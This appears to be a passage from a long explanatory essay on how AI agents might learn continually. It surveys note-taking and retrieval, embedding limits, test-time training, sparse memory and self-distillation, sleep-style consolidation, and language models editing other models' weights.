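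New software offers fewer chances to catch an early mistake. SlopCodeBench, by Gabriel Orlanski and colleagues, measures how coding agents' work deteriorates when they repeatedly extend a program to meet changing requirements. On Snorkel AI's site in late November 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest solve rate at 32.1%, with the newer GPT-6 Astra at 31.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 29.6%. Astra was much better than Sol at learning unfamiliar games but had no advantage on this benchmark.

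In this kind of work, the program itself is part of the agent's memory. If the agent puts the tax rate in twenty places to save time on Monday, it has to find and change all twenty when the rate changes on Friday. Even accurate notes might not help much, because the agent lacked the judgement on Monday to keep the rate in one place.

The same problems become more serious for agents that run continuously, such as OpenAI's Dots, which are meant to stay active between requests instead of starting up for a single task. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, finds that they adapt mostly through retrieval, written reflections, records of past experience and skill libraries, without updating their weights. It describes this as an external form of the stability–plasticity dilemma. An always-on agent has more chances to learn than a single-task agent, but its notes also have more time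 to go out of date. If it saves ten notes a day and 2% of them go out of date each month, then after a year roughly 400 of its about 3,650 notes are wrong.

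## Facts, skills and the limits of retrieval

### Knowing that and knowing how

The agents in these experiments mostly wrote down facts, such as that one column holds prices in cents, a server needs a restart, or an opponent folds too often. In the 1940s the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished this kind of knowledge, knowing *that* something is so, from knowing *how* to do something. A person can know every rule of chess and still play badly, and a good cook may be unable to explain what she does differently from a bad one. Ryle also argued that skill can't consist of consulting facts. If acting intelligently always required considering a rule first, then choosing that rule intelligently would require considering another rule, and so on without end. Psychologists now speak of declarative knowledge (knowing that) and procedural knowledge (knowing how).

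The best-known evidence that the brain treats facts and skills differently comes from Henry Molaison. In 1953 a surgeon removed most of the hippocampus from both sides of his brain to treat severe epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could hold a conversation and remembered much of his early life, but he forgot new people and events within minutes. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror, which is hard at first because the movements look reversed. Over three days he made fewer and fewer mistakes and kept much of his improvement from one day to the next, even though he didn't remember doing the task before.

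### Fast and slow memory

Complementary learning systems theory, which James McClelland and colleagues proposed in 1995, holds that the brain stores new events separately because one network can't learn quickly without overwriting what it already knows. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, changes its connections gradually and extracts what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus can record a single event immediately because, according to Transformer, it stores memories in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, so a new memory doesn't automatically overwrite the rest. It then replays important memories to the cortex over time. Replay mixes new material with old, which is also what let the two-weight network learn both of its tasks. Mirror drawing depends on other parts of the brain, so Molaison could still improve at it.

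*Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to language models. Attention over the context window corresponds to the hippocampus, and the weights correspond to the cortex. In a frozen model, nothing moves from the context window into the weights.

This is why people compare language models to amnesics. Transformer, for example, compared them to the hero of *Memento*. The comparison is inexact, and it becomes less accurate once the model can take notes.

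| | Old knowledge | New facts | New skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molaison | Mostly kept | Almost all lost | Some kept |
| Frozen model without notes | Kept | Lost after the session | Lost after the session |
| Frozen model with notes | Kept | Kept if the model writes them down | Kept only as far as text or code can convey them |

Molaison got better at mirror drawing without knowing that he had practised. An agent with a diary might not improve with practice, even though the diary would record exactly how often it had practised.

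### Whether a note can carry a skill

The sceptic claims that written notes cannot convey tacit skill, which people can exercise but can't fully put into words. Such a skill limits a frozen model only if the model lacks it after training, no text that fits in the context window can supply it, and practice that changed the weights would supply it. Many skills don't meet all three conditions. A note can call up a skill the model already has, and the human-written skill files in SkillLearnBench gave a frozen agent procedures it could rarely carry out without them.

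Learning a codebase mostly means learning facts, such as where things are, which tests fail at random and why somebody chose an odd design. Experienced engineers may also have a feel for which changes will cause trouble, but a model trained on millions of other programs starts with much of that feel and can always reread the code.

Dennis and colleagues measured how well different kinds of memory preserve this knowledge. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write ten long software-development conversations, then asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, 1,146 questions about them. One version of the model had the full conversation in its context window. A second had a conversation that software had compacted three times to about a sixth of its length, with some 60,000 tokens of new work added each time. A third had no context, but the researchers had trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on facts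 from the conversations.

| Share of questions answered correctly | User's preferences | Fixes for past errors | Project facts | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 31.8% | 9.1% | 7.7% | 11.8% |
| Three rounds of compaction | 62.0% | 36.3% | 31.5% | 36.8% |
| Adapter | 94.3% | 74.6% | 78.2% | 80.4% |
| Full conversation in the window | 91.1% | 93.0% | 89.3% | 90.1% |

Compaction performed badly, and most of the decline came in the first round. But plain context beat the adapter's trained weights on project facts and error fixes. The adapter did better only on preferences, by about three points, a difference that could be due to chance.

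Dennis and colleagues conclude that developers should replace compaction with nightly training. Their experiment doesn't establish that, because it doesn't include the obvious alternatives: agents that keep notes or search their old conversations. The setup also somewhat favored the adapter, because its training examples had the same question-and-answer format as the test, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the training material, extracted the test questions and marked the answers.

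The paper calls the error fixes "procedural", but they are written statements about what to do, so in Ryle's terms they are closer to "knowing that" than to "knowing how". This probably explains why compaction damaged them about as badly as the project facts, a result that Dennis and colleagues find at odds with human amnesia, in which procedural memory survives best. One of the paper's examples teaches the model that Python's standard library has no function called hmac.new(), when it does. An engineer who found that line in a notes file could delete it, but an error in an adapter is much harder to spot.

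A client's taste is harder to write down than a codebase. Some preferences are easy to state, such as a rule against puns in headlines, and those in the table are of this sort. The client may recognise the rest only on seeing it. An agent can still save examples, such as forty of the client's edits, before and after, and put them in its context window the next time. Patel's experience of writing essays with a model suggests that this helps, since the model started making good suggestions after it had seen a paragraph he had rewritten. Saved examples can therefore convey some taste that nobody has put into words. It is unknown whether an agent using them could match an editor with six months on the job, and the questions in Dennis and colleagues' test are too simple to settle this.

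The sceptic's argument is strongest for musical instruments, as in Patel's saxophone lesson. Suppose a frozen model controls a robot that has to play the violin, and nothing in its training resembles bowing. Text is a poor way to teach it how thousands of small movements affect the sound. But an agent that can program can train a second, smaller network on recordings of the robot's attempts and keep that network as a tool. The new skill is then stored in the smaller network's weights rather than the language model's. This takes a lot of practice data, though, and it doesn't help with a skill the model has to use in its own reasoning, such as judging whether a negotiator is bluffing.

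So the argument from frozen weights depends on whether a harmful project is more like learning a codebase or more like learning the violin.

### How an agent searches its notes

When knowledge can be written down, an agent still has to find the right text. It can do this with retrieval augmentation, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2020, according to Transformer. AI companies now use it widely, including when a chatbot searches the web.

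The common method uses embeddings. A neural network turns each document into a fixed number of coordinates, called a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The software scales every vector to length one and stores it. When a query arrives, the same network turns it into a vector u, and the software scores each document vector v by the cosine of the angle between them, which for vectors of length one is

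u·v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d.

The retriever returns the k documents with the highest scores. If vectors had only two coordinates, a query about failed refunds might be (0.6, 0.8). A note on the refund service at (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.96, a note on old invoices at (0, 1) would score 0.8, and a note on the test server at (1, 0) would score 0.6. If k is 2, the retriever gives the model the notes on the refund service and old invoices. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026) describes a memory system that retrieves whole past sessions this way, and reports that the system's gains don't depend on a more sophisticated search.

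Retrieval can miss a useful note because the query has to resemble it. Suppose the agent moving the online shop to a new payment provider is about to delete a database table that no program seems to use. It searches for the table's name and finds nothing alarming. The relevant note is about the auditors, who are coming in March and will want last year's figures. It doesn't mention the table, so it scores low, and the agent would have to suspect a connection with the audit before it could search for one. Someone who had worked at the company for a year might feel uneasy about deleting the table. The agent can reduce the risk by running several searches or reading an index of its notes before any irreversible step, but both help only if something in the index looks relevant.

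A model can use knowledge stored in its weights without searching for it. One of the agents evaluated in *Harness the Memory* (2026) sends the question straight to a model with a trained adapter, with no retrieval step. This removes the problem of choosing a query, but the model may still fail to recall the relevant fact.

### More combinations than a vector can represent

Embeddings also have a mathematical limit. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, consider a store of n documents in which any set of k documents might be the right answer to some query. They require the right documents to outscore all the others by a margin of at least 2γ. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n, and each vector has d coordinates, then

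C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d.

The proof bounds how many queries fit in the available space. Any two different sets of k documents each contain a document that the other lacks, and under each set's query, that set's document must outscore the other by the full margin. The two queries must therefore be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around them don't overlap. All such balls fit inside one large ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, the large ball has ((1 + γ)/γ)^d times the volume of a small one, so there can be at most that many queries.

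With γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly typical, a million documents need at least 12 coordinates if the sets are pairs, 52 if they contain ten documents and 3,296 if they contain a thousand. Most embeddings for searching the web have fewer than a thousand coordinates. An always-on agent might write only 3,650 notes in a year, and for sets of ten notes the bound is then 28 coordinates. Real systems need more than these minimums, but the theorem on its own does little to limit an agent searching its own notes.

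Weller and colleagues got more worrying results with their LIMIT dataset. It has 50,000 short documents describing what people like, such as Hawaiian pizza and sports cars, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes X?", each with two correct answers. The answers all come from 46 of the documents, which can form 1,035 different pairs. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the correct documents among their top hundred results. With only those 46 documents to search, the best embedding model still got less than 60% of the correct ones into its top two.

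The limit on vector length can't fully explain that last result. The researchers could represent all the pairs among 46 documents with only 12 coordinates when they adjusted the vectors directly to fit the answers, and the models they tested had between 1,024 and 4,096. Unfamiliarity with the task doesn't fully explain it either, because training a model on similar examples raised the share of correct documents that appeared in its top ten from near zero to at most 2.8%. Weller and colleagues suspect other weaknesses in the models' design.

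Other kinds of search do better. BM25, an old keyword method, came close to a perfect score on LIMIT, although its score on the small version fell by more than 89% when the researchers replaced words with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". Gemini 2.5 Pro read all 46 documents in the small version and all 1,000 questions at once, and answered every question correctly. An agent with a modest set of notes can avoid much of the problem by searching for exact words as well as meanings, collecting more documents than it needs and reading them itself. An agent with millions of documents has to rely on the first search to find the right few hundred.

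### Lessons spread over many notes

Even a perfect search returns separate records, and some lessons can be learned only from the whole collection. Suppose a client accepts 60% of headlines that contain a number and 50% of those that don't. If an agent retrieves ten examples of each, it will typically see six acceptances with numbers and five without, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. An editor who had worked with the client on several hundred headlines might have absorbed the preference without noticing it.

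An agent that can write code could count the acceptances across its archive and save the result as a new note. But it would have to think of checking for numbers in headlines, rather than question marks, proper names or anything else that might matter. Training on the archive doesn't require anyone to choose the pattern in advance. The system in *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation* therefore uses an adapter for what recurs across many sessions, such as the user's interests and how people and projects are related, and retrieval for the exact dates, names and figures that a fixed number of weights can't reliably store.

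### What trained weights fail to use

*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) found that storing knowledge in weights has a weakness too, so retrieval may be more than a stopgap. McClelland, who helped create complementary learning systems theory, co-wrote the paper.

Latent learning is learning something that isn't useful now but may be later. The idea comes from experiments with rats in the first half of the twentieth century. A rat that was neither hungry nor thirsty would walk past food and water in a maze. If the experimenters put it back in the maze when it was hungry, it hurried to where the food had been. Lampinen and colleagues argue that neural networks mostly fail at latent learning with what they store in their weights. A model trained on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" can say whom Plato taught, but often can't say who taught Aristotle. If the sentence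 is in its context window, it answers both questions easily.

In a cleaner test, they trained a transformer on thousands of codebooks, each of which assigned output symbols to 40 input symbols. Some assignments appeared in a codebook's definition but never in the exercises that used the codebook to encode messages. After training, the model could recite the definitions, and it could encode with those assignments when the definition was in its context. Without the definition there, it scored close to zero on them.

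When Lampinen and colleagues put the relevant document back into the context along with a few irrelevant ones, the model did very well. Retrieval also helped significantly in a maze task where the agent had to reach objects it had often passed but never had to look for. Its scores were still well below those for targets it had looked for before.

These models were small and trained from scratch, and the researchers ensured that the right document was always among those retrieved. They call this "oracle" retrieval and acknowledge that it avoids the hard part. Retrieval also worked well only if the training data included documents where learning from context helped. Without them, the model scored about 12% on reversed facts and 6% on the codebooks. Large language models see many such documents in training, so this condition is less of a concern for them.

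Given this result, training the note about the auditors into the weights of the agent with the database table might not help, because the agent would have learned it as an answer to questions about auditors. Developers can generate extra training material that uses each fact in many ways, and Dennis and colleagues' adapters learned from about twenty practice conversations per extracted fact. But someone then has to guess in advance what the fact will be needed for, whereas a model with the note in its context can work that out when the need arises.

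### Which changes needed new weights

Harrington and colleagues compared the alternatives more directly by applying eight methods to one small model, Qwen3-8B. The methods came from four families: rewriting the model's prompt or playbook, supervised fine-tuning on examples, reinforcement learning, and compressing context into a small added component or temporary weight changes. Then they varied what the model had to keep up with.

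| What changed | Which methods coped | Which did not |
|---|---|---|
| The subject: using tools, then finance, then biology | Fine-tuning that also held the model close to its previous version | Rewritten prompts, which learned finance fast and then lost it |
| Facts on Wikipedia, month by month | Reinforcement learning, modestly | Context compression, which barely learned the new facts |
| A weak trend in company filings, 2015–2020 | Fine-tuning close to the previous version; one compression method | Rewritten prompts and ordinary reinforcement learning |

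In a fourth setting, agents carried out chains of actions in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. The researchers tested only a playbook and fine-tuning, and both helped. A playbook drawn from earlier attempts raised the success rate of a larger model, Qwen-32B, on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Qwen3-8B initially completed no chains of three or more steps. After the researchers fine-tuned it on successful attempts by stronger models, it completed 40% of the three-step chains. These results don't fairly compare playbooks with fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned model learned from stronger models' attempts rather than its own.

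Harrington and colleagues conclude that prompts alone are not enough for most kinds of change, though the evidence is uneven. In the test on company filings, the model had to predict whether a share price would rise in the following 30 days. The best fine-tuning method raised accuracy on future years from about 50% to about 62%. But each year had only 50 test filings, so a single year's score could easily be off by seven points by chance.

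When the researchers filtered the Wikipedia data, an apparent loss of old facts disappeared. Many of the "changes" in the original data were only formatting edits, and on that data the fine-tuning method that did best on separate subjects fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on unchanged facts. In the filtered test, most methods learned almost none of the new facts. Two that used reinforcement learning or learned from the model's own attempts scored about 0.22 in the final month, compared with about 0.17 for the untrained model. None of the eight methods used retrieval, although a system that could look up the current Wikipedia page would be the natural choice for this job, so the test can't show that keeping up with changed facts requires changing a model's weights.

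The strongest evidence for changing the weights comes from the three unrelated subjects, where one fine-tuned model ended at or above its starting level in all three. One of the prompt-rewriting methods improved on finance by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain after moving on to biology. But the method kept rewriting a single prompt and never changed the network, so anyone who had saved the finance prompt could easily recover the old performance by reloading it, as long as the agent could recognize a finance question.

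## Changing the weights during use

A saved prompt can preserve only what somebody put into words, so researchers have looked for ways to let experience change a model's weights while people are using it. The main obstacle is that most weights are used for more than one task, which is also the cause of catastrophic forgetting.

### What a single update does

For example, a memory with three weights, (1, 1, 0), could respond to a query by multiplying each weight by the matching number in the query and adding the results. For the query (1, 1, 0) it returns 2, which is correct. Now it has to learn to return 3 for the query (0, 1, 1). It currently returns 1, which is 2 too low.

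One step of gradient descent on the squared error, ½(3 − answer)², changes each weight by

step size × error × matching number in the query.

With a step size of 0.5, the changes are 0.5 × 2 × (0, 1, 1) = (0, 1, 1), and the weights become (1, 2, 1). The new query now gets the correct answer, 2 + 1 = 3. But the old query's answer has changed from 2, which is still correct, to 1 + 2 = 3, because both queries use the middle weight.

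A sparse update would change only the last weight, which the old query doesn't use. With a step size of 1, the weights become (1, 1, 2). The new query gets 1 + 2 = 3 and the old one still gets 2. This works only as long as the memory has a weight that old queries don't use.

### Test-time training

Damage to old knowledge matters less if the model discards the changes afterwards, as it does in most test-time training. This means changing some of a model's parameters while it processes the input it is being used on. The approach of Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, was meant to avoid the ever-growing cache of a standard transformer. Recurrent networks, an older design, avoid it by keeping a summary of fixed size, but they struggle to fit a long text into it. Sun and colleagues made the summary a small model in its own right, with weights W, and trained it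 on the text as it came in:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓ(Wₜ₋₁; xₜ).

Here xₜ is the list of numbers for the current token, η is the step size, and ∇ℓ is the gradient, which shows how the error ℓ changes with each weight. The error is

ℓ(W; xₜ) = ‖f(θ_K xₜ; W) − θ_V xₜ‖²,

where f is the small model and the tables θ_K and θ_V do much the same work as the key and value tables in attention. The small model thus learns to respond to each key with its value, just as the three-weight memory learned to respond to a query with a number. Ordinary training sets the tables before release (the outer loop), and only W changes during use (the inner loop).

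In networks of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, this method's predictions kept improving as the text got longer, while those of Mamba, a modern recurrent network, stopped improving after 16,000 tokens. The method's main weakness was speed, especially when the small model had two layers, because the hardware had to keep moving the small model's weights in and out of memory.

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) replaced the key-and-value exercise with next-token prediction, the task language models already train on. The model reads about a thousand tokens, takes one gradient step on its prediction errors, and reads on with the new weights. Its attention covers only the latest 8,000 tokens, so older material can survive only in the changed weights. The updates affect only the feedforward blocks (the parts of a layer that process each token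 separately) in the last quarter of the network. Each of these blocks has a second, fixed block beside it to protect what the model learned in training.

A model trained in the usual way gains little from such updates, so the researchers also trained the starting weights W₀ for the purpose. During training, the model updates itself as it reads each text, and the outer loop adjusts W₀ to lower the average error along the way:

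L(W₀) = (1/T) Σₜ ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁).

A 3-billion-parameter version of the model made as good use of contexts of up to 128,000 tokens as a transformer with full attention did, and it read the longest ones 2.7 times as fast. Its predictions were slightly better, but it was already ahead in the first thousand tokens, before its first update, so learning from the text can't explain the whole advantage. Tandon and colleagues suggest that its starting weights can be specialized for the text immediately ahead because later updates will adapt them to the rest.

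The self-updating model was very bad at recalling details. When the researchers hid a passkey in 128,000 tokens of text, a model with full attention found it 99% of the time and the self-updating model found it 6% of the time. A model with the same 8,000-token window and no updates found it 7% of the time. Since the window covers about 6% of the text, both were probably finding the passkey only when it was inside the window. Training the self-updating model was also 3.4 times slower than training with full attention on texts of 8,000 tokens, and most pre-training uses short texts.

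This system meets Byrnes's requirement that continual learning use a real learning algorithm to change the weights. But it makes only about 128 updates over 128,000 tokens, not the millions he has in mind, and it returns to W₀ before the next text. Keeping the changes may be worthwhile when one input leads into the next. Tandon and colleagues cite a robot controller that trained on its own video stream and improved much more without resets.

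Some large models already use the simplest version of test-time training under another name. If the small model is linear, its update rule is the same as DeltaNet's, and DeltaNet's successor, Gated DeltaNet, is part of the large model Kimi Linear. Engineers usually think of the changing weights as a running summary, which is lost when the session ends. So whether the changes last and what they can store matter more than whether any weights change during use.

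The most impressive case is AlphaProof. According to Tandon and colleagues, it tackled each Olympiad problem by generating easier related problems and training on them with reinforcement learning. A computer can check the proofs, so the training could rely on knowing whether each attempt had worked. For ordinary text, researchers have more recently studied how to choose what to train on. In *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026), the model first picks out the relevant passages. On a 4-billion-parameter model, this added a delay at the start, but on long texts it had less overhead than comparable methods.

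### Models that write their own training material

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method that lets a model rewrite new material before training on it. The paper compares this to a student making notes for an exam. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", usually a list of the passage's implications. For instance, from "refunds go through a separate service", it might write "switching off the payment provider does not stop refunds". It then trains an adapter on these sentences and has to answer questions about the passage without seeing it.

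The outer loop teaches the model to write better self-edits. The researchers generate several for each passage, train a separate copy of the model on each, and test the copies. They then train the original model to write more self-edits like the ones that helped. More elaborate kinds of reinforcement learning proved unstable.

This raised accuracy on questions about the passages from 33.5% to 47.0%, and the model's own material worked better than material from the much larger GPT-4.1. In a second experiment, a model with a billion parameters chose how to train itself on visual puzzles from the original ARC benchmark, for example by rotating the examples or changing the step size. After the outer loop, 72.5% of its self-edits (29 of 40) led to a correct answer, up from 20%. The researchers had picked the eight puzzles used because a model of this size could solve them with the right training.

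SEAL's main weakness is that it needs a test for everything it learns, with questions whose answers are already known, and daily work rarely supplies one. The outer loop also takes a lot of compute. One round on the 11 training puzzles, with 15 self-edits each, meant training 165 copies of the model. Finally, the reward depends only on the new material. In the three-weight example, the update that spoiled the old answer would receive the full reward because it got the new one right.

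The model also has less freedom than the name "self-adapting" suggests. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, including its scaffold. In SEAL, a self-edit can only supply training data and settings for a procedure that people designed.

### Sparse memory

The sparse update in the three-weight example depended on knowing which weight the old query didn't use. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, found a way to estimate this in a language model. They replaced one feedforward block in a model of 1.3 billion parameters with a memory layer, a pool of a million slots that each hold a key and a value. Every token looks up only the few slots whose keys match it best. To store something new, the method scores each slot and changes only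 those with the highest scores:

score = (slot's share of lookups in the new material) × log((B + 1)/(b + 1)),

where B is the number of batches in a sample of general text and b is the number of those batches that use the slot. Search engines use a similar formula, called TF-IDF, to find words that are common in one document and rare elsewhere.

The formula picks the right weight in the three-weight example if each weight is treated as a slot and the old query as the only background batch. The new query uses the middle and last weights once each, so each accounts for half of its lookups. The old query also uses the middle weight, so that weight scores ½ × ln(2/2) = 0. The last weight, which the old query doesn't use, scores ½ × ln(2/1), or about 0.35, so it gets the update.

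Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, changing 500 slots at each step. They compared this with full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, and low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin tables to them. For a table of 2,048 by 2,048 weights, the thin tables might hold 65,536 numbers instead of 4.2 million. But their product can still change every entry in the big table, so training fewer numbers doesn't confine the damage to a few places.

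| Method | Fall in score on other general-knowledge questions |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89% |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | 71% |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 11% |

The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the others. A simpler training procedure that suited it better helped somewhat, but it also forgot less when all three methods used the same procedure. Choosing the slots well was essential, because the model forgot catastrophically again when the researchers updated every slot that the new material touched.

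A bigger concern is that the model may forget earlier facts over a long stream of new ones. The background sample never changes, so the formula protects what the model knew before release but doesn't specifically protect what it has learned since. If 1,000 facts each took 500 separate slots, they would use half the pool. The tests also covered facts, which an agent could have kept in a notes file. One practical drawback has become less serious, because *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models that have already finished pre-training.

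### Networks that learn at several speeds

Google researchers have tried to make room for new material by letting old material fade. Their Titans design adds two terms to the update rule of test-time training:

Sₜ = βSₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ),
Mₜ = (1 − α)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ.

M stands for the memory's weights. The term βSₜ₋₁ carries part of the previous change forward, so a surprising event also affects how the weights change for the tokens just after it. The factor 1 − α makes the memory fade. If α were always 0.01, about 37% of an association would remain after 100 steps (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), but the network can set α differently for each token.

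Nested Learning, a later proposal from the same group, treats a network as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. The group used this idea to build Hope, an architecture whose memory blocks update at different intervals. Suppose one block updates every thousand tokens and another every million. An odd remark in a single email could noticeably change the fast block, but it would be a tiny part of each update to the slow block, which should therefore keep mainly information that recurs.

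Tandon and colleagues group Titans and Nested Learning with the methods that learn to match keys with values, which they see as a weakness. In their 760-million-parameter model, replacing this matching with next-token prediction lowered the error from 2.819 to 2.806, more than half of the total gain they got from test-time training. They tested a close relative of Titans, so the result doesn't measure Titans or Hope directly. It is also unclear how, in a model whose blocks learn at different speeds, useful information gets from a fast block to a slow one before it fades.

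### Moving the context into the weights

Self-distillation transfers what a model can do with an example in view to the same model without it. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a question together with an expert's answer, and the student sees only the question. The student writes its own answer, and training moves its probabilities closer to the teacher's at every token. The basic measure of the distance between them is

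D = Σ p_student × log(p_student / p_teacher),

which is zero when the two agree. Suppose the student gives "npm" a probability of 0.8 and "pnpm" 0.2, while the teacher, which can see the user's correction, gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The distance is then 0.8 ln 8 + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. When training has brought it close to zero, the model will usually write "pnpm" with no correction in its context.

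Conventional fine-tuning makes a model copy the expert's wording, including features unrelated to the skill. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that learning from the teacher changes the model less, because the teacher's answers are in the model's own style. In a test on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B, the teacher's answers were about half as far from the original model's as those of a model fine-tuned on the expert's text (0.68 against 1.26 on a version of the scale above).

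The model then learned three skills in turn: using software tools, answering science questions and medical reasoning. With self-distillation it learned each skill and kept the others, whereas with conventional fine-tuning its performance on each skill fell once it began learning the next. This is some of the best evidence that a single set of weights can accumulate skills, though the test covered only three narrow skills, far fewer than a person learns over a career.

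The method can only pass on what the teacher gets right. On the tool-use questions, the model solved 42% by itself and 100% with the expert's answer in view. The answer was to the same question, which makes the 100% less impressive, but the researchers read 50 of the teacher's reasoning traces and found all of them valid. In Byrnes's thought experiment, a model with linear algebra textbooks in its context still can't answer hard questions, so it would have little to teach itself. It might get further by learning the early chapters before it reads the later ones, but the experiments don't test this. The method also needs an expert's answer, and an agent at work may have only its own attempts.

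Google's "sleep" framework combines self-distillation with memory that updates at several speeds. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, an October 2026 post by Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni, proposes a separate phase, inspired by the brain's replay of recent memories, in which a language model integrates new facts and strengthens its reasoning. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) describes how this works in Hope. During sleep, the model uses answers it generates itself to distil recent, temporary knowledge into lasting weights. A further phase is for self-improvement.

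The paper tests consolidation on its own, against the same model without sleep and against elastic weight consolidation, an older method that penalises changes to weights important to earlier tasks. In one test, the model learns to translate unfamiliar languages, either one alone or one after another, to measure how much learning the second interferes with the first. These are sensible tests of forgetting, but they can't show whether a model that slept every night would be more useful to work with after six months.

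Some methods called "sleep" don't give a model lasting memory. In a method by Lee and colleagues, the model goes over recent text several more times before clearing its cache, compressing the text into temporary weights. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) reports that more passes helped on artificial tasks, but that it was unclear whether the mechanism would help models adapt if they were trained on ordinary web text.

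### Whether GPT-6 Astra can edit a model's weights

All of these methods use gradient descent to decide how the weights should change. In a different approach, which Takehi and colleagues at MIT call weight-space programming, a general-purpose language model reads another network's weights and writes new values for some of them, much as a programmer would edit code. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, listed under "recursive self-improvement" their claim that GPT-6 Astra could "directly and usefully edit LLM weights".

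*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reports that Astra changed 131,072 of the 0.8 billion weights in a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and its score on the mathematics test MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Astra did this without teaching the model any mathematics. The model had often repeated itself until it ran out of room, and Astra traced the problem to two layers and corrected it there. The Russian news report *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) ("like gene editing for neural networks") says that 93% of the model's answers hit the limit of 32,768 tokens before the edit, and 33.1% afterwards. When the MIT team tried this on Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely got stuck in loops, they found no significant improvement.

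Astra also relied on more than inspecting the weights. According to Inc. Russia, it could run programs, test its ideas on mathematics problems and get feedback, and the successful session took about 20 hours. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* warns that an edit found this way may come from search rather than understanding. When the model tested in that paper had to read networks without running code, it relied mostly on simple arithmetic within single layers and on prior knowledge. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) goes further, proposing a method that optimises weights just by running the network forward and observing the results.

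Later experiments support a modest version of the claim. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested several leading models on 42 tasks that involved reading, repairing or writing weights. The models could write working controllers of a few thousand weights without running them, but could not yet repair language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.535 out of 1. The published summary doesn't include Astra, so these results don't refute the MIT result, but they do suggest that leading models can't do the Qwen repair routinely.

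*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports more favourable results. Leading models edited weaker ones to perform new tasks, using sixteen examples. The finished edits did about as well as fine-tuning, some by changing only a few thousand weights. On a 7-billion-parameter model, six finished edits averaged 89.7%, against 73.0% for low-rank fine-tuning. But leaving out unfinished attempts makes the method look better than it is, and the editors also drew on what they already knew about the tasks. The paper concludes that the technique "adds legibility, not accuracy", because a person can tell from the edited weights what the change was for.

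So Astra can improve another model by editing that model's weights, at least when the model has a fault that a small change will fix. Astra's own weights stay the same, so this isn't continual learning by Astra. But it gives a frozen agent another way to put a skill into weights, if the agent has a small model of its own to edit. The 27-billion-parameter model that edited itself comes closer to continual learning, but its changes didn't outlast the session.

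### What keeps these methods out of products

Most of the language models whose weights changed in these experiments had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the 27-billion-parameter model that edited itself was still far smaller than the largest open models. There is therefore little evidence from frontier models. AlphaProof shows that training during use can contribute to outstanding results in formal mathematics, and Kimi Linear uses a very simple relative of the technique. None of this work reports a general-purpose assistant that carries lasting weight changes from one user's session to the next, and Google Research, which is promoting an alternative, still describes deployed language models as "largely static". AI companies have sold fine-tuning for years, but the customer chooses the examples and decides when to train.

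One reason is that private weights make a model expensive to serve. A provider saves money by reading the weights from memory once for many customers. Suppose a model takes up 100 GB and the hardware reads 10 TB a second. One reading takes 0.01 seconds and can produce a token for each of 100 customers. If each customer had a private copy, producing those tokens would take 100 readings, or a full second. If they instead shared the model and each had a small adapter of 0.1 GB, reading all 100 adapters would add only 0.001 seconds. Serving costs therefore rule out a full copy for each customer, but not a small set of personal weights.

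Updating the weights also takes computation. As a rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading it, and self-distillation has to generate an answer first. This is inefficient for a simple fact. Lin and colleagues' method changes up to 500 slots of 1,024 numbers per step, or about 1 MB at two bytes per number, to store something that would fit in a 100-byte note. Weight changes make more sense for things that are hard to capture in notes, such as a client's taste. But the experiments mostly test facts and short tasks with clear answers, so they provide little evidence about whether these methods would capture such things.

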